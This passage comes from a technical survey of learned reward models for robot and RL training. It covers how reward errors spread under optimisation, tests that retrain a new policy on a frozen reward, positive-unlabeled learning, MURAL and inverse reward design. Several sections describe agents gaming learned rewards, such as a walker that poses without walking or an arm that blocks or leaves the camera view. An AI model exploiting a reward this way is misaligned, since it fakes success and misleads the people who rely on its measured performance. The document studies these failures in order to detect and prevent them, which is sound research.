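This holds exactly, because every pair of a success and a failure involves either W or N. The 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, which gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

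The rarer a class of failures is, the less it affects the AUROC. In the cup example, 100 rollouts of the initial policy contain 6 successes, 4 wrong cups and 90 that achieve nothing. There are 6 × 94 = 564 pairs of a success and a failure, and only 24 of them involve a wrong cup. A reward model that ranks all 24 incorrectly and the other 540 correctly has an AUROC of 540/564, or 0.957.

The learned reward that made the wrong cup almost five times as common has an even higher AUROC, 560/564 or 0.993. It misranks only four pairs, those in which the single rim grip, which scores 0.1, is compared with each of the four wrong cups, which score 0.7. If the rim grip scored 0.8, the AUROC would be exactly 1, and optimisation at β = 0.2 would still raise the wrong cup's frequency from 4% to 17.6%.

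Calculating a separate AUROC for each class of failure is therefore not enough. AUROC compares failures only with successes, but a mistake spreads when it scores higher than the rollouts it can replace, and most of those are other failures. On the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32.

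Luo and colleagues found out why by rescoring stored rollouts with different instructions. Successful rollouts, which had opened the middle drawer, averaged 0.68 under the correct instruction and 0.75 under "open the top drawer". Wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged about 0.60 under both. Under "pick up the cup", both groups scored below 0.02. Robometer's scores evidently distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but hardly distinguish one drawer from another. Subtracting the top-drawer score from the middle-drawer score made the ranking worse, placing wrong-object failures above successes in about four pairs out of five.

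When optimisation is strong enough, the problem does show up in the success rate. In separate experiments, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a rule for choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run on the drawer task, training with Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes and reduced successes from 12 to 4. The wrong drawer had the highest scores here, so training eventually favoured it over the right one.

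### Three predictions made before training

The stacking task allowed a stricter test because Luo and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training anything. The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so when it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the red cube. The result therefore depends on which stack Robometer scores higher. When both cubes are reddish, Robometer gives higher scores to whichever cube is taken from the lower position in the camera image. When the decoy is blue, colour affects the score more than position does.

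| Arrangement | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube in upper position, near-red decoy in lower | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Red cube in lower position, near-red decoy in upper | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Red cube in upper position, blue and near-red decoys in lower, trained together | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement, so in the top row, training on Robometer ended 68.8 points worse than training on the true reward (95% interval 61.0 to 76.9). In the other two arrangements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model, task and training method can therefore produce a very good policy or a very bad one, depending on where the red cube is.

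The bottom row is the most informative because, to predict it correctly, the researchers had to know how the policy chooses as well as how the model scores. The policy chooses one position for both decoys, and Robometer's scores, averaged over the two, favour the position of the red cube. If the policy could respond to each decoy separately, the rule would instead predict more stacks of the near-red one.

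### A check before optimisation

These predictions need only the initial policy's rollouts, so the same reasoning gives a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, the suspected kind of failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the average score of the suspected failure with the average for the rollouts it competes with. If it is higher, expect training to make that failure more common.

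The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in Luo and colleagues' studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person can supply the labels by watching the videos. The check's predictions were right in all nine studies that fine-tuned the whole diffusion policy, and the researchers had made seven of them before training. In the experiments with fixed noise sequences, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings.

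The size of the predicted change is less reliable. For the drawer task with Robometer, reweighting the initial rollouts predicts a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, while the rise in the actual runs was about 10 points. Reweighting can't account for new behaviour that fine-tuning creates.

Choosing the right comparison in the last step matters too. When the near-red decoy was in the upper position, stacks of it scored about 0.52, far above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts. An engineer who compared them with all rollouts would have expected more decoy stacks, but training eliminated them. The right comparison was with stacks of the red cube in the same arrangement, which averaged 0.73.

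The check also can't find a kind of failure unless an engineer has thought to label it. Someone had to suspect that the robot might open the upper drawer before counting how often it did. All nine studies concern the same kind of failure, acting on the wrong object.

The check can also find a failure only if the initial policy already produces it. If a mistake occurs in 1% of rollouts, a sample of 120 has a 30% chance of missing it (0.99¹²⁰). If it occurs in 0.1%, even a sample of 512 has a 60% chance of missing it. Strong optimisation can still make such a mistake common. At β = 0.1, if the mistake gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, its share of rollouts rises from 0.1% to 96%. Repeating the check on the partly trained policy would help, since the mistake is then more common, but it requires labelling new rollouts each time.

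### Scoring an edited picture

When the check predicts trouble, gentler optimisation only delays it, since wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint of the Robometer runs. Luo and colleagues changed the reward instead. After each simulated rollout, they restored the simulator to each of the eight frames, moved every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the edited frames. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the edited frames show that drawer in its starting position, so the robot gets little credit for moving it. The method doesn't require success labels or retraining the reward model.

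On the drawer task, this *re-rendered reward* lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained this way in simulation had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, 13.3 points lower than the Robometer policies (95% interval 3.3 to 23.3).

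When the researchers rendered the pictures again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. They also tried a simpler rule that gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves more than a millimetre. Under this rule, success on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 episodes, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

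Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so it can't score rollouts on a real robot directly. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names, and the method would penalise a robot that has to move an unnamed object out of the way. It also corrects only one kind of over-estimation. For the cup robot, putting the wrong cup back on the table in the re-rendered image would remove the reward for shelving it, but the image of a rim grip wouldn't change, so that grip would still get an unfairly low score.

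### Training a new policy from scratch

The success check has another weakness when the reward model and the policy learn together. The reward keeps changing, so the policy that engineers test has trained on a series of rewards, and its success doesn't show that the final reward model alone could have trained it. In the Atari experiments, for example, the frozen reward models had worked in their original runs but gave new agents misleading rewards in three games.

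Adversarial imitation is an extreme case. When training works perfectly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 on everything the expert and the agent do, so the reward is flat. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) state in *f-IRL* that after convergence such a reward can't train a new policy from scratch, and that its users discard it. Their method aims to learn a fixed reward that can, and they test it by training a new policy to convergence on each learned reward.

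*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, applies this test to rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers train a policy, the *sampler*, alongside the reward model to supply the clips for comparison. After reward learning ends, they freeze the reward and train a second, randomly initialised policy on it, the *relearner*. They then score both policies with the true reward. Simulated annotators make the comparisons from the true reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so human error plays no part.

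In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparison, for a total of one to eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. With more sampler training, the samplers performed better but the relearners performed worse. Choosing the setting with the best sampler performance would therefore have selected the rewards least able to train a new policy.

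The likely reason is that a well-trained sampler supplies few clips of beginners' mistakes, which is similar to Sapora and colleagues' explanation for rewards learned from demonstrations. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the clips they recorded. The clips' true rewards were mostly high in the eight-million-step setting and much more spread out in the one-million-step setting. In a small gridworld with a single goal, longer sampler training did not harm the relearners.

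A relearner can fail because its reward is too flat to learn from, or because the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Another experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* isolates the second cause. Its gridworld has two halves joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward favours staying in the "inside" half. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the other half, where the learned reward sometimes had spurious high peaks. The researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward instead of letting it explore, so difficulty in learning can't explain a bad result. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

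When the researchers averaged five reward networks instead of using one, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so testing them alone would not have distinguished a reward that was safe to reuse from one that often wasn't.

Someone who only wants a working policy can keep the sampler and discard the reward, as long as the sampler does the job in the environment where it will be used. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method learns a policy and shouldn't be described as learning a reward. People often want to reuse the reward, for example with a better training algorithm or a different kind of network, and for that they need to know whether it can train a new policy.

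A reward model that passes the relearning test once can still fail when a new policy trains on it for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes rewards that combine a hand-written formula with corrections from a network trained on comparisons. New policies trained on these rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during reward learning, which limits how hard the policy optimises the reward.

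A relearner can also do well with a faulty reward model if it trains in the same environment as that model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted reward models directly to the true reward on an expert's rollouts. In two gridworlds, policies trained on the learned and true rewards had almost identical returns, although the two rewards differed substantially. By examining what the learned reward responded to, the researchers could describe changes to the environment that would make it favour behaviour with a true return of zero. A relearning test could reveal this fault only if someone made those changes first.

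## Learning from successes without counting the rest as failures

A relearning test can show that a reward has collapsed, but repairing it requires changing how the model learns. Żołna and colleagues improved adversarial imitation by removing successful episodes from the negative examples, but they needed the true reward to find them. Positive-unlabeled learning attempts the same correction without that reward by treating the rollouts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The normalized-maximum-likelihood classifier keeps the negative labels but measures how strongly the data support them.

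### Measuring the cost of failures without labelled failures

*Positive-unlabeled learning* trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. Xu and Denil use the expert's demonstrations as the positives and the agent's rollouts as the mixture. They argue that people who use imitation learning usually want the task done, so the discriminator should separate successes from failures, whether they came from the expert or the agent.

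Let L₁(A) be a classifier's average loss on a set A if every example in A is labelled a success, and L₀(A) its average loss if every example is labelled a failure. P is the set of demonstrations, U the set of rollouts, and N the failures among the rollouts. The *class prior* η is the share of successes in U. If somebody had labelled the rollouts, training would minimise

η L₁(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N)

Nobody has labelled them, so N is unknown. But U consists of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η. If the robot's successes look like the demonstrations, then

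L₀(U) = η L₀(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N)

and therefore

(1 − η) L₀(N) = L₀(U) − η L₀(P)

The right-hand side needs only demonstrations, rollouts and a value for η.

In the cup example, 6% of the initial policy's rollouts are successes. Suppose a classifier accepts any rollout that ends with a cup on the shelf, and let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The classifier accepts 10% of the rollouts and all the demonstrations, so the formula gives 0.10 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.04. This is the share of rollouts that end with the wrong cup on the shelf. The formula therefore gives the share of rollouts that are wrongly accepted, but it doesn't identify which ones they are.

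### The non-negative estimator

With the usual logarithmic loss, L₀(P) is the average of −log(1 − D) over the demonstrations, which grows without limit as D approaches 1. The formula subtracts η times this average, so a network flexible enough to memorise the demonstrations can lower its total loss indefinitely. If η is 0.5, the subtracted term is 3.5 when D is 0.999 on every demonstration and 4.6 when D is 0.9999.

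The cost of accepting failures can't really be negative, so a negative estimate is a warning sign. In the error-rate version of the cup example, a classifier that accepts every demonstration and no rollouts has an estimated cost of 0 − 0.06 = −0.06. Xu and Denil therefore adopt a correction that Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017, and minimise

η L₁(P) + max(−β, L₀(U) − η L₀(P))

Here β is a small tolerance for noise, which they set to zero in all but one of their experiments. (It has nothing to do with the β of KL-regularised optimisation.) When the estimated cost falls below −β, the algorithm takes a training step that pushes it back up, which raises D on rollouts and lowers it on demonstrations. Memorisation thus triggers its own correction. (The 2019 preprint states this formula correctly, but its expanded version exchanges the demonstrations and the rollouts. The 2020 conference paper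 prints both correctly.)

It is less obvious what the new objective does for unusual successes. Without the non-negative correction, a behaviour x contributes

−η p_expert(x) log D(x) − (p_agent(x) − η p_expert(x)) log(1 − D(x))

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives D(x) = η p_expert(x)/p_agent(x), provided that this is at most 1. Like the ideal adversarial discriminator, this rises with the ratio of the two frequencies, so apart from ties at the upper limit, both discriminators rank behaviours in the same order.

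The later policy always shelves the red cup but grips it at the rim half the time. Every rollout is a success, so η is 1, and D for the rim grip is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04. The adversarial discriminator also gave it 0.04. A discriminator that distinguishes the two grips perfectly will underestimate the unusual one with either objective. The advantage of positive-unlabeled learning must therefore come when data is limited, when it discourages the network from separating successes by irrelevant details.

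### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks. In walker, a two-legged body has to walk forward. In lifting, a robot arm picks a banana-shaped object out of a tray that also holds three coloured blocks. In stacking, the arm puts the red block on the blue one. They used demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, with 50 trajectories each for walker and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminators saw only camera images, while the policies received the exact positions of the arm and objects, so that differences in performance would reflect the learned reward.

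All methods, including ordinary adversarial imitation, came close to the expert in walker. In lifting, adversarial imitation failed from the start unless the researchers randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images. Positive-unlabeled learning, which used the same distortions, learned faster than this strengthened baseline and came close to the expert. In stacking, the baseline began to overfit after 10 million steps. Positive-unlabeled learning peaked much higher, but still below the expert.

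The discriminators' scores in lifting support the proposed explanation. Xu and Denil measured how often each discriminator classified states as successes:

| States scored | Adversarial discriminator | Positive-unlabeled discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used in training | Success throughout | 100% success |
| Held-out demonstrations | Falls as training continues | 100% success |
| Held-out failures | Near 0% | Near 0% |

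The adversarial discriminator memorised its demonstrations, as in Żołna and colleagues' experiments, but the positive-unlabeled discriminator didn't. However, the same expert policy produced both sets of demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how either discriminator would score an unfamiliar kind of success.

The positive-unlabeled discriminator also accepted more of the agent's rollouts as the agent improved, until the accepted share approached η, which was 0.5. Xu and Denil count this as correct behaviour, but it is weak evidence of that because the objective pushes the accepted share towards η whatever the true share of successes.

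In another lifting experiment, the blocks were cubes in the demonstrations but longer and thinner in the agent's environment, so the discriminator could easily tell demonstrations from rollouts. The positive-unlabeled methods again did better than their counterparts. A discriminator that relied on the blocks' shape would accept all the demonstrations and none of the rollouts, and the non-negative correction penalises that pattern.

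The fix was incomplete, since performance in both robot-arm tasks eventually levelled off and declined. Xu and Denil suspect that the theory behind the estimator, which assumes a fixed dataset and the right class prior, doesn't hold for a dataset that changes throughout training.

The experiments also don't show that the method works with very few demonstrations. Each robot-arm episode lasts 400 steps, so 50 trajectories contain 20,000 time steps and 200 contain 80,000. A trained policy can easily produce that many demonstrations in a simulator, but a person guiding a real arm might record ten.

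### Suppressing unreliable predictions

The same estimator can reduce over-estimation in a reward model trained on ratings. Xu and Denil first trained a network to predict the true reward on 50 or 200 trajectories, taken from every stage of another policy's training. They then trained a discriminator with the rated states as positives and the agent's experience as the unlabeled mixture. A positive here is a state where the reward model's prediction is reliable, so failures can also be positives. The agent receives the predicted reward when the discriminator's output, D, exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise.

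Without the discriminator, agents found several exploits. The walker struck a walking pose and stood still. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera so that no objects were visible. The discriminator cut the reward as soon as the gripper left the picture or the objects began to disappear.

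With this protection, agents did about as well on the lifting task as agents trained on the true reward, and they reached the best possible performance on the stacking task. The researchers also tried labelling all the agent's experience as unreliable. This worked at first in both tasks, but performance later declined because the discriminator overfitted to the rated states. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a proposed penalty for uncertainty, helped only briefly in the walker task because none of the models was reliable on the new states.

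But this variant suppresses reward for unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad. If the rated trajectories contain no rim grips, the discriminator may classify the rim grip as unreliable and reduce its reward to zero. The variant also does not correct errors among familiar states. If the reward model scores a wrong cup highly, the cup keeps that score as long as it looks enough like the rated states.

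### Choosing the class prior

The class prior, η, largely determines how much unlabeled behaviour the discriminator classifies as success. In lifting, a low η led it to classify everything as failure, including held-out demonstrations, and a high η led it to classify everything as success. The best policies came from η = 0.5. For adversarial imitation, Xu and Denil tried different values and chose 0.25 for walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Repeating this search requires some way to tell which policy does the task best, which is the kind of judgement the learned reward was supposed to replace.

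Suppose an engineer sets η to 10% in the cup example, although only 6% of rollouts are successes. The classifier that accepts any shelved cup now has an estimated cost of 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the estimate omits its errors on the wrong cup. A classifier that accepts only the red cup has an estimated cost of 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. In response, the correction raises scores on the rollouts, and scores for the wrong cups may well rise first because those cups look so much like the ones in the demonstrations.

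Even a correct η doesn't ensure that the classifier accepts the right rollouts. Suppose η is 6% and the ten demonstrations contain no rim grips. A classifier that accepts only handle grips has an estimated loss of 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. Training then pushes up the scores of other rollouts, roughly until the classifier accepts another 1% of them. Accepting the rim grips would bring the estimate to zero, but so would accepting a quarter of the wrong cups. Xu and Denil acknowledge that their objective leaves the choice of unlabeled positives to the classifier's inductive bias.

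The right value of η also changes during training. If the robot's success rate rises from 6% to 90%, the share of successes in its stored experience rises too, although more slowly because old rollouts remain. Xu and Denil kept η fixed. They suggest raising it on a schedule or estimating it as training proceeds, but they tested neither.

### What the theory guarantees

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, work out how much data such a classifier needs when the class prior is unknown. Their results depend on whether the set of candidate classifiers contains a perfect one.

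If it does, a simple rule works without η. Discard every classifier that rejects a known positive, and choose the remaining one that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples. To keep the error below ε, this takes a number of positives and of unlabeled examples that each grow like

d/ε

ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of examples that the candidate classifiers can label in every possible way. For a large neural network it is enormous, so the bound shows how the requirement scales but doesn't give a practical number of demonstrations.

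The guarantee assumes that the positives are a random sample of all successes. Demonstrations aren't, because experts habitually favour some ways of succeeding over others. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the mismatch by comparing a group's share of the positive sample with its share of all successes. Their r is the smallest ratio of the first share to the second, over all groups of successes on which two candidate classifiers can disagree. The number of positives needed then grows like d/(rε), and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

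Rim grips make up 2% of the expert's successes but one in six of the initial policy's, so r is 0.12 and the bound on demonstrations rises about eightfold. For the later policy, which uses the rim half the time, r is 0.04 and the bound rises 25-fold. If the expert never grips the rim, r is zero and there is no guarantee. This is because the rule for choosing a classifier favours one that accepts fewer rollouts. Given ten demonstrations with the handle grip, it selects a classifier that accepts only handle grips over one that accepts any grip on the red cup.

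The class prior becomes essential when no candidate classifier is perfect. Imagine a camera that shows a cup on the shelf but not its colour, and suppose that every rollout ends in this same picture. In one world 90% of the cups are red, and in another only 10% are. The demonstrations and the unlabeled rollouts look identical in both worlds, so no method can tell which one it is in. The better choice errs 10% of the time and the worse choice errs 90% of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David turn this construction into a theorem. Without knowledge of the class prior, the best possible guarantee is an error of

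max(η, 1 − η) / min(η, 1 − η)

times that of the best candidate classifier.

With η = 6%, the factor is 15.7. If the best classifier errs on 1% of rollouts, the guarantee allows an error of almost 16%, although a classifier that rejects everything errs on only 6%. A rough estimate of η helps a lot. The factor falls to 2.3 if an engineer estimates η at 10%, and to 1 if they know it exactly. But these theorems apply to a fixed mixture, and reinforcement learning changes the mixture with every update.

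### Copied answers and reference answers

Language-model developers have a similar problem interpreting user behaviour. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer probably found it useful, but users may also be satisfied by an answer they only read. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats copied answers as positives and all others as unlabelled.

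They argue that ordinary positive-unlabeled learning doesn't fit these data, because it typically assumes that every unlabeled answer has the same chance of being good. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy good conversation. The method, ImplicitRM, therefore estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user liked it, and t, that the user would copy an answer of this kind if they liked it. The probability that an uncopied answer is good is then

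p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If p is 0.5, this gives 9% for a factual answer with t = 0.9 and 47% for conversation with t = 0.1. Training alternates between calculating these probabilities and using them as soft labels to update both estimates.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated answers. They simulated the user behaviour by hiding some of the positive ratings and all the negative ones. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the hidden preferences and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

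| Treatment of uncopied answers | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled learning | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback came from no longer treating a lack of response as rejection. This mattered most when users rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over treating every lack of response as negative was about 0.65 when users responded to 10% of good answers and about 0.10 when they responded to 90%.

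Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But the copying data determine only the product pt. If users copy 9% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 90% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 90% of the ones they like. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the copying data, much as η has to be supplied separately in robotics. The method also doesn't account for users clicking by mistake.

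Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, start from a single positive per question. A large "teacher" model writes one reference answer, and a small "student" model writes several of its own, which count as unlabeled because some may be just as good. The student then scores each of its answers with the reference in view. If r is an answer's score minus the reference's own score, the answer receives a weight proportional to

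σ(γr) exp(r/τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the constants γ and τ control how strongly the weights favour high scores. With both constants at 1, answers with margins of 0, −1 and −3 receive 83%, 16% and 0.4% of the weight. Training moves the student's probabilities towards these shares, with a KL penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The method borrows the idea of positive-unlabeled learning but not its estimator, so it has no class prior and no correction for hidden successes. The weights always add up to 1, so even if all the student's answers are wrong, the one it scores highest still gets the most weight. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights preserve the order of the student's scores, but that order may be wrong. If the student scores answers by their similarity to the reference rather than their correctness, a correct answer that takes an unusual route will get little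 weight.

### Fitting each state as a success and as a failure

Success classifiers that count every visited state as a negative have the same problem with hidden successes, and they also give the agent little guidance on the way to its goal. In a maze example from *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a classifier trained to convergence gives a reward near zero everywhere except at the goal. Stopping training early or penalising large weights smooths the reward, but can move its peak away from the goal.

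MURAL keeps the success examples as positives and the visited states as negatives. It replaces the ordinary classifier's output with *conditional normalized maximum likelihood*, which scores a state by how easily the classifier could fit either label:

1. Add the state to the dataset as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability of success it now gives the state. Call this p₁.
2. Add the state to the original dataset as a failure instead, refit, and record the probability of failure. Call this p₀.
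3. Set the reward to p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

A state unlike anything in the data is easy to fit as either a success or a failure, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is close to 0.5. A state among many similar failures is hard to fit as a success, so p₁ is low. If p₁ is 0.05 and p₀ is 0.99, the reward is 0.048.

The reward has an exact formula when the classifier stores a separate probability for each state and doesn't generalise between states. Suppose a state appears g times among the success examples and the agent has visited it n times. Adding one success makes the best-fitting probability of success (g + 1)/(n + g + 1), and adding one failure makes the best-fitting probability of failure (n + 1)/(n + g + 1). Normalising gives

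reward = (g + 1) / (n + g + 2)

For a state that isn't among the success examples, g is zero and the reward after n visits is 1/(n + 2). The reward is 1/2 before the first visit, 0.1 after eight visits and about 0.01 after a hundred. An ordinary classifier gives such a state a reward of zero from the first visit.

The table applies the formula to the cup example, treating each outcome as a state. It assumes ten success examples of the usual kind and 1,000 rollouts of the initial policy.

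| Outcome | Visits | Ordinary classifier | Normalized maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success | 50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Unusual success | 10 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Wrong cup | 40 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Nothing achieved | 900 | 0 | 0.001 |

The order is right, but partly by luck, because the rim grip scores above the wrong cup only because the robot has tried it less often. Swapping their frequencies would swap their scores. Without generalisation, the method just rewards novelty, and it can distinguish good novel behaviour from bad only by similarity to the success examples.

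In Li and colleagues' tests, refitting a network twice for every state took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or more than four hours for each training round of 1,000 steps. MURAL uses *meta-learning*, which here means training the network's starting weights so that a single gradient step approximates a full refit. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, pushing, picking up a ball, opening a door, walking a four-legged robot through a maze, and moving an object with a robotic hand. Each task came with 150 success examples. Over five runs per task, MURAL outperformed both the earlier success-classifier method of Fu and colleagues and methods that add a bonus for novelty. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

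Further experiments tested the effects of novelty and similarity separately. When the researchers removed the success examples from MURAL's classifier and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward, performance was poor, so novelty alone doesn't explain the results. They also divided a maze into a grid and shuffled the coordinates, which made nearby places look unrelated. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, whereas the earlier classifier failed. However, MURAL did better with the original coordinates.

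One experiment tested whether an agent could find successes missing from the examples. The agent started in the middle of a two-sided maze, with five success examples on the left. Five rewarded regions on the right were closer, but no example showed them. MURAL first drew the agent left, then kept it exploring until it found the regions on the right. With the earlier classifier, the agent never found them. MURAL's optimism about unfamiliar states got the agent to those regions, but it was the environment's true reward, which the agent could discover by visiting, that identified them as successes. A robot without a true reward might try the rim grip for the same reason, but the grip's score would fall towards zero with each further attempt unless the classifier treated it as similar to the success examples.

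MURAL measures similarity partly with a distance set by hand. A very flexible network could fit almost any single state as either a success or a failure, which would make the reward about 0.5 nearly everywhere. To prevent this, Li and colleagues weight the training data by closeness to the state in question, and they tuned the range of this weighting for each task. This is reasonable when states are lists of positions, as they were in these experiments, but with camera images, closeness may again favour the wrong cup over the rim grip.

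The method also relies on the agent trying unfamiliar behaviour safely and often enough for the novelty reward to fade. If engineers froze the classifier, an unfamiliar behaviour would keep its reward of about 0.5. KL-regularised optimisation at β = 0.2 would then multiply its frequency relative to behaviour with no reward by about 12, even if the behaviour was a new way of dropping the cup rather than shelving it.

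## Caution about behaviour the model has not seen

MURAL gives unfamiliar states a reward of about 1/2, which encourages an agent to explore. More cautious methods leave the data unchanged and make the agent rely less on the learned reward where it may be wrong.

### Reading a designed reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt, grass and targets in mind, so her reward includes no penalty for lava. A robot that optimises the reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the settings she designed it for, but not in others.

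Let φ count the squares of each terrain on a route, and let w hold the reward per square, so that the route's reward is w · φ. For any reward v that Alice might write, φ(v) is the average count when the robot optimises v on the training maps. The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on those maps:

P(v | w) = exp(κ w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here w is the true reward, κ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(κ w · φ(v)) over all the rewards she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true reward is then

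P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(κ w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ(v) is zero for every v. The weight for lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it has no effect on either. If the robot's prior belief about lava doesn't depend on the other weights, Alice's reward doesn't change that belief.

To plan cautiously, the robot samples several rewards from this distribution and takes the route whose lowest total reward across the samples is highest. Suppose each dirt square has a reward of −1 and the sampled rewards for a lava square are −10, 0 and 10. The short route crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and the long route crosses seven dirt squares.

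| Route | Reward as written | Average over samples | Worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −3 | −3 | −13 |
| Long, on dirt | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Averaging reward over the sampled weights doesn't make the agent avoid lava, because the good and bad possibilities for lava cancel. The agent takes the detour only if it plans for the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more broadly as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

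In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps, and cautious robots drove into it less often than literal ones. The method also worked when the robot received 50 noisy measurements per square instead of terrain labels, as long as Alice's reward was a linear function of those measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

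Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot measures every reward relative to the reward for one particular action. That action then scores zero under every sampled reward, so the robot prefers it unless some alternative scores higher under all of them. The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it is uncertain. The average terrain count from training worked best as the reference point in the tests, and it makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that on the training maps.

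The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In one approximation, the robot optimises the written reward on the training maps, treats the resulting behaviour as expert demonstrations, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger κ means more of these simulated demonstrations.

For the cup robot, this caution rules out a legitimate success as well as an exploit. The earlier classifier's five features always agreed in training, so any non-negative weights that add up to 8 fit the data equally well. In the worst case for the wrong cup, all the weight is on the cup's colour, and the predicted chance of success falls from 92% to 2%. But the rim grip also falls to 2% in its own worst case, where all the weight is on the handle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava also avoids an unfamiliar "giant pot of gold". They suggest using the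 robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

The method can also fail if none of its candidate reward functions resembles the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a linear function of those values probably couldn't represent what Alice wants.

### Planning against a set of candidate rewards

Inverse reward design needs a prior belief about rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without one and use only the set F of rewards that fit the feedback. When the goal is to find a good policy, they choose the π that minimises

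max over r in F of (best achievable return under r − return of π under r)

The difference in brackets is the *regret* of π under r. Minimising its maximum protects against picking one fitting reward arbitrarily and optimising it.

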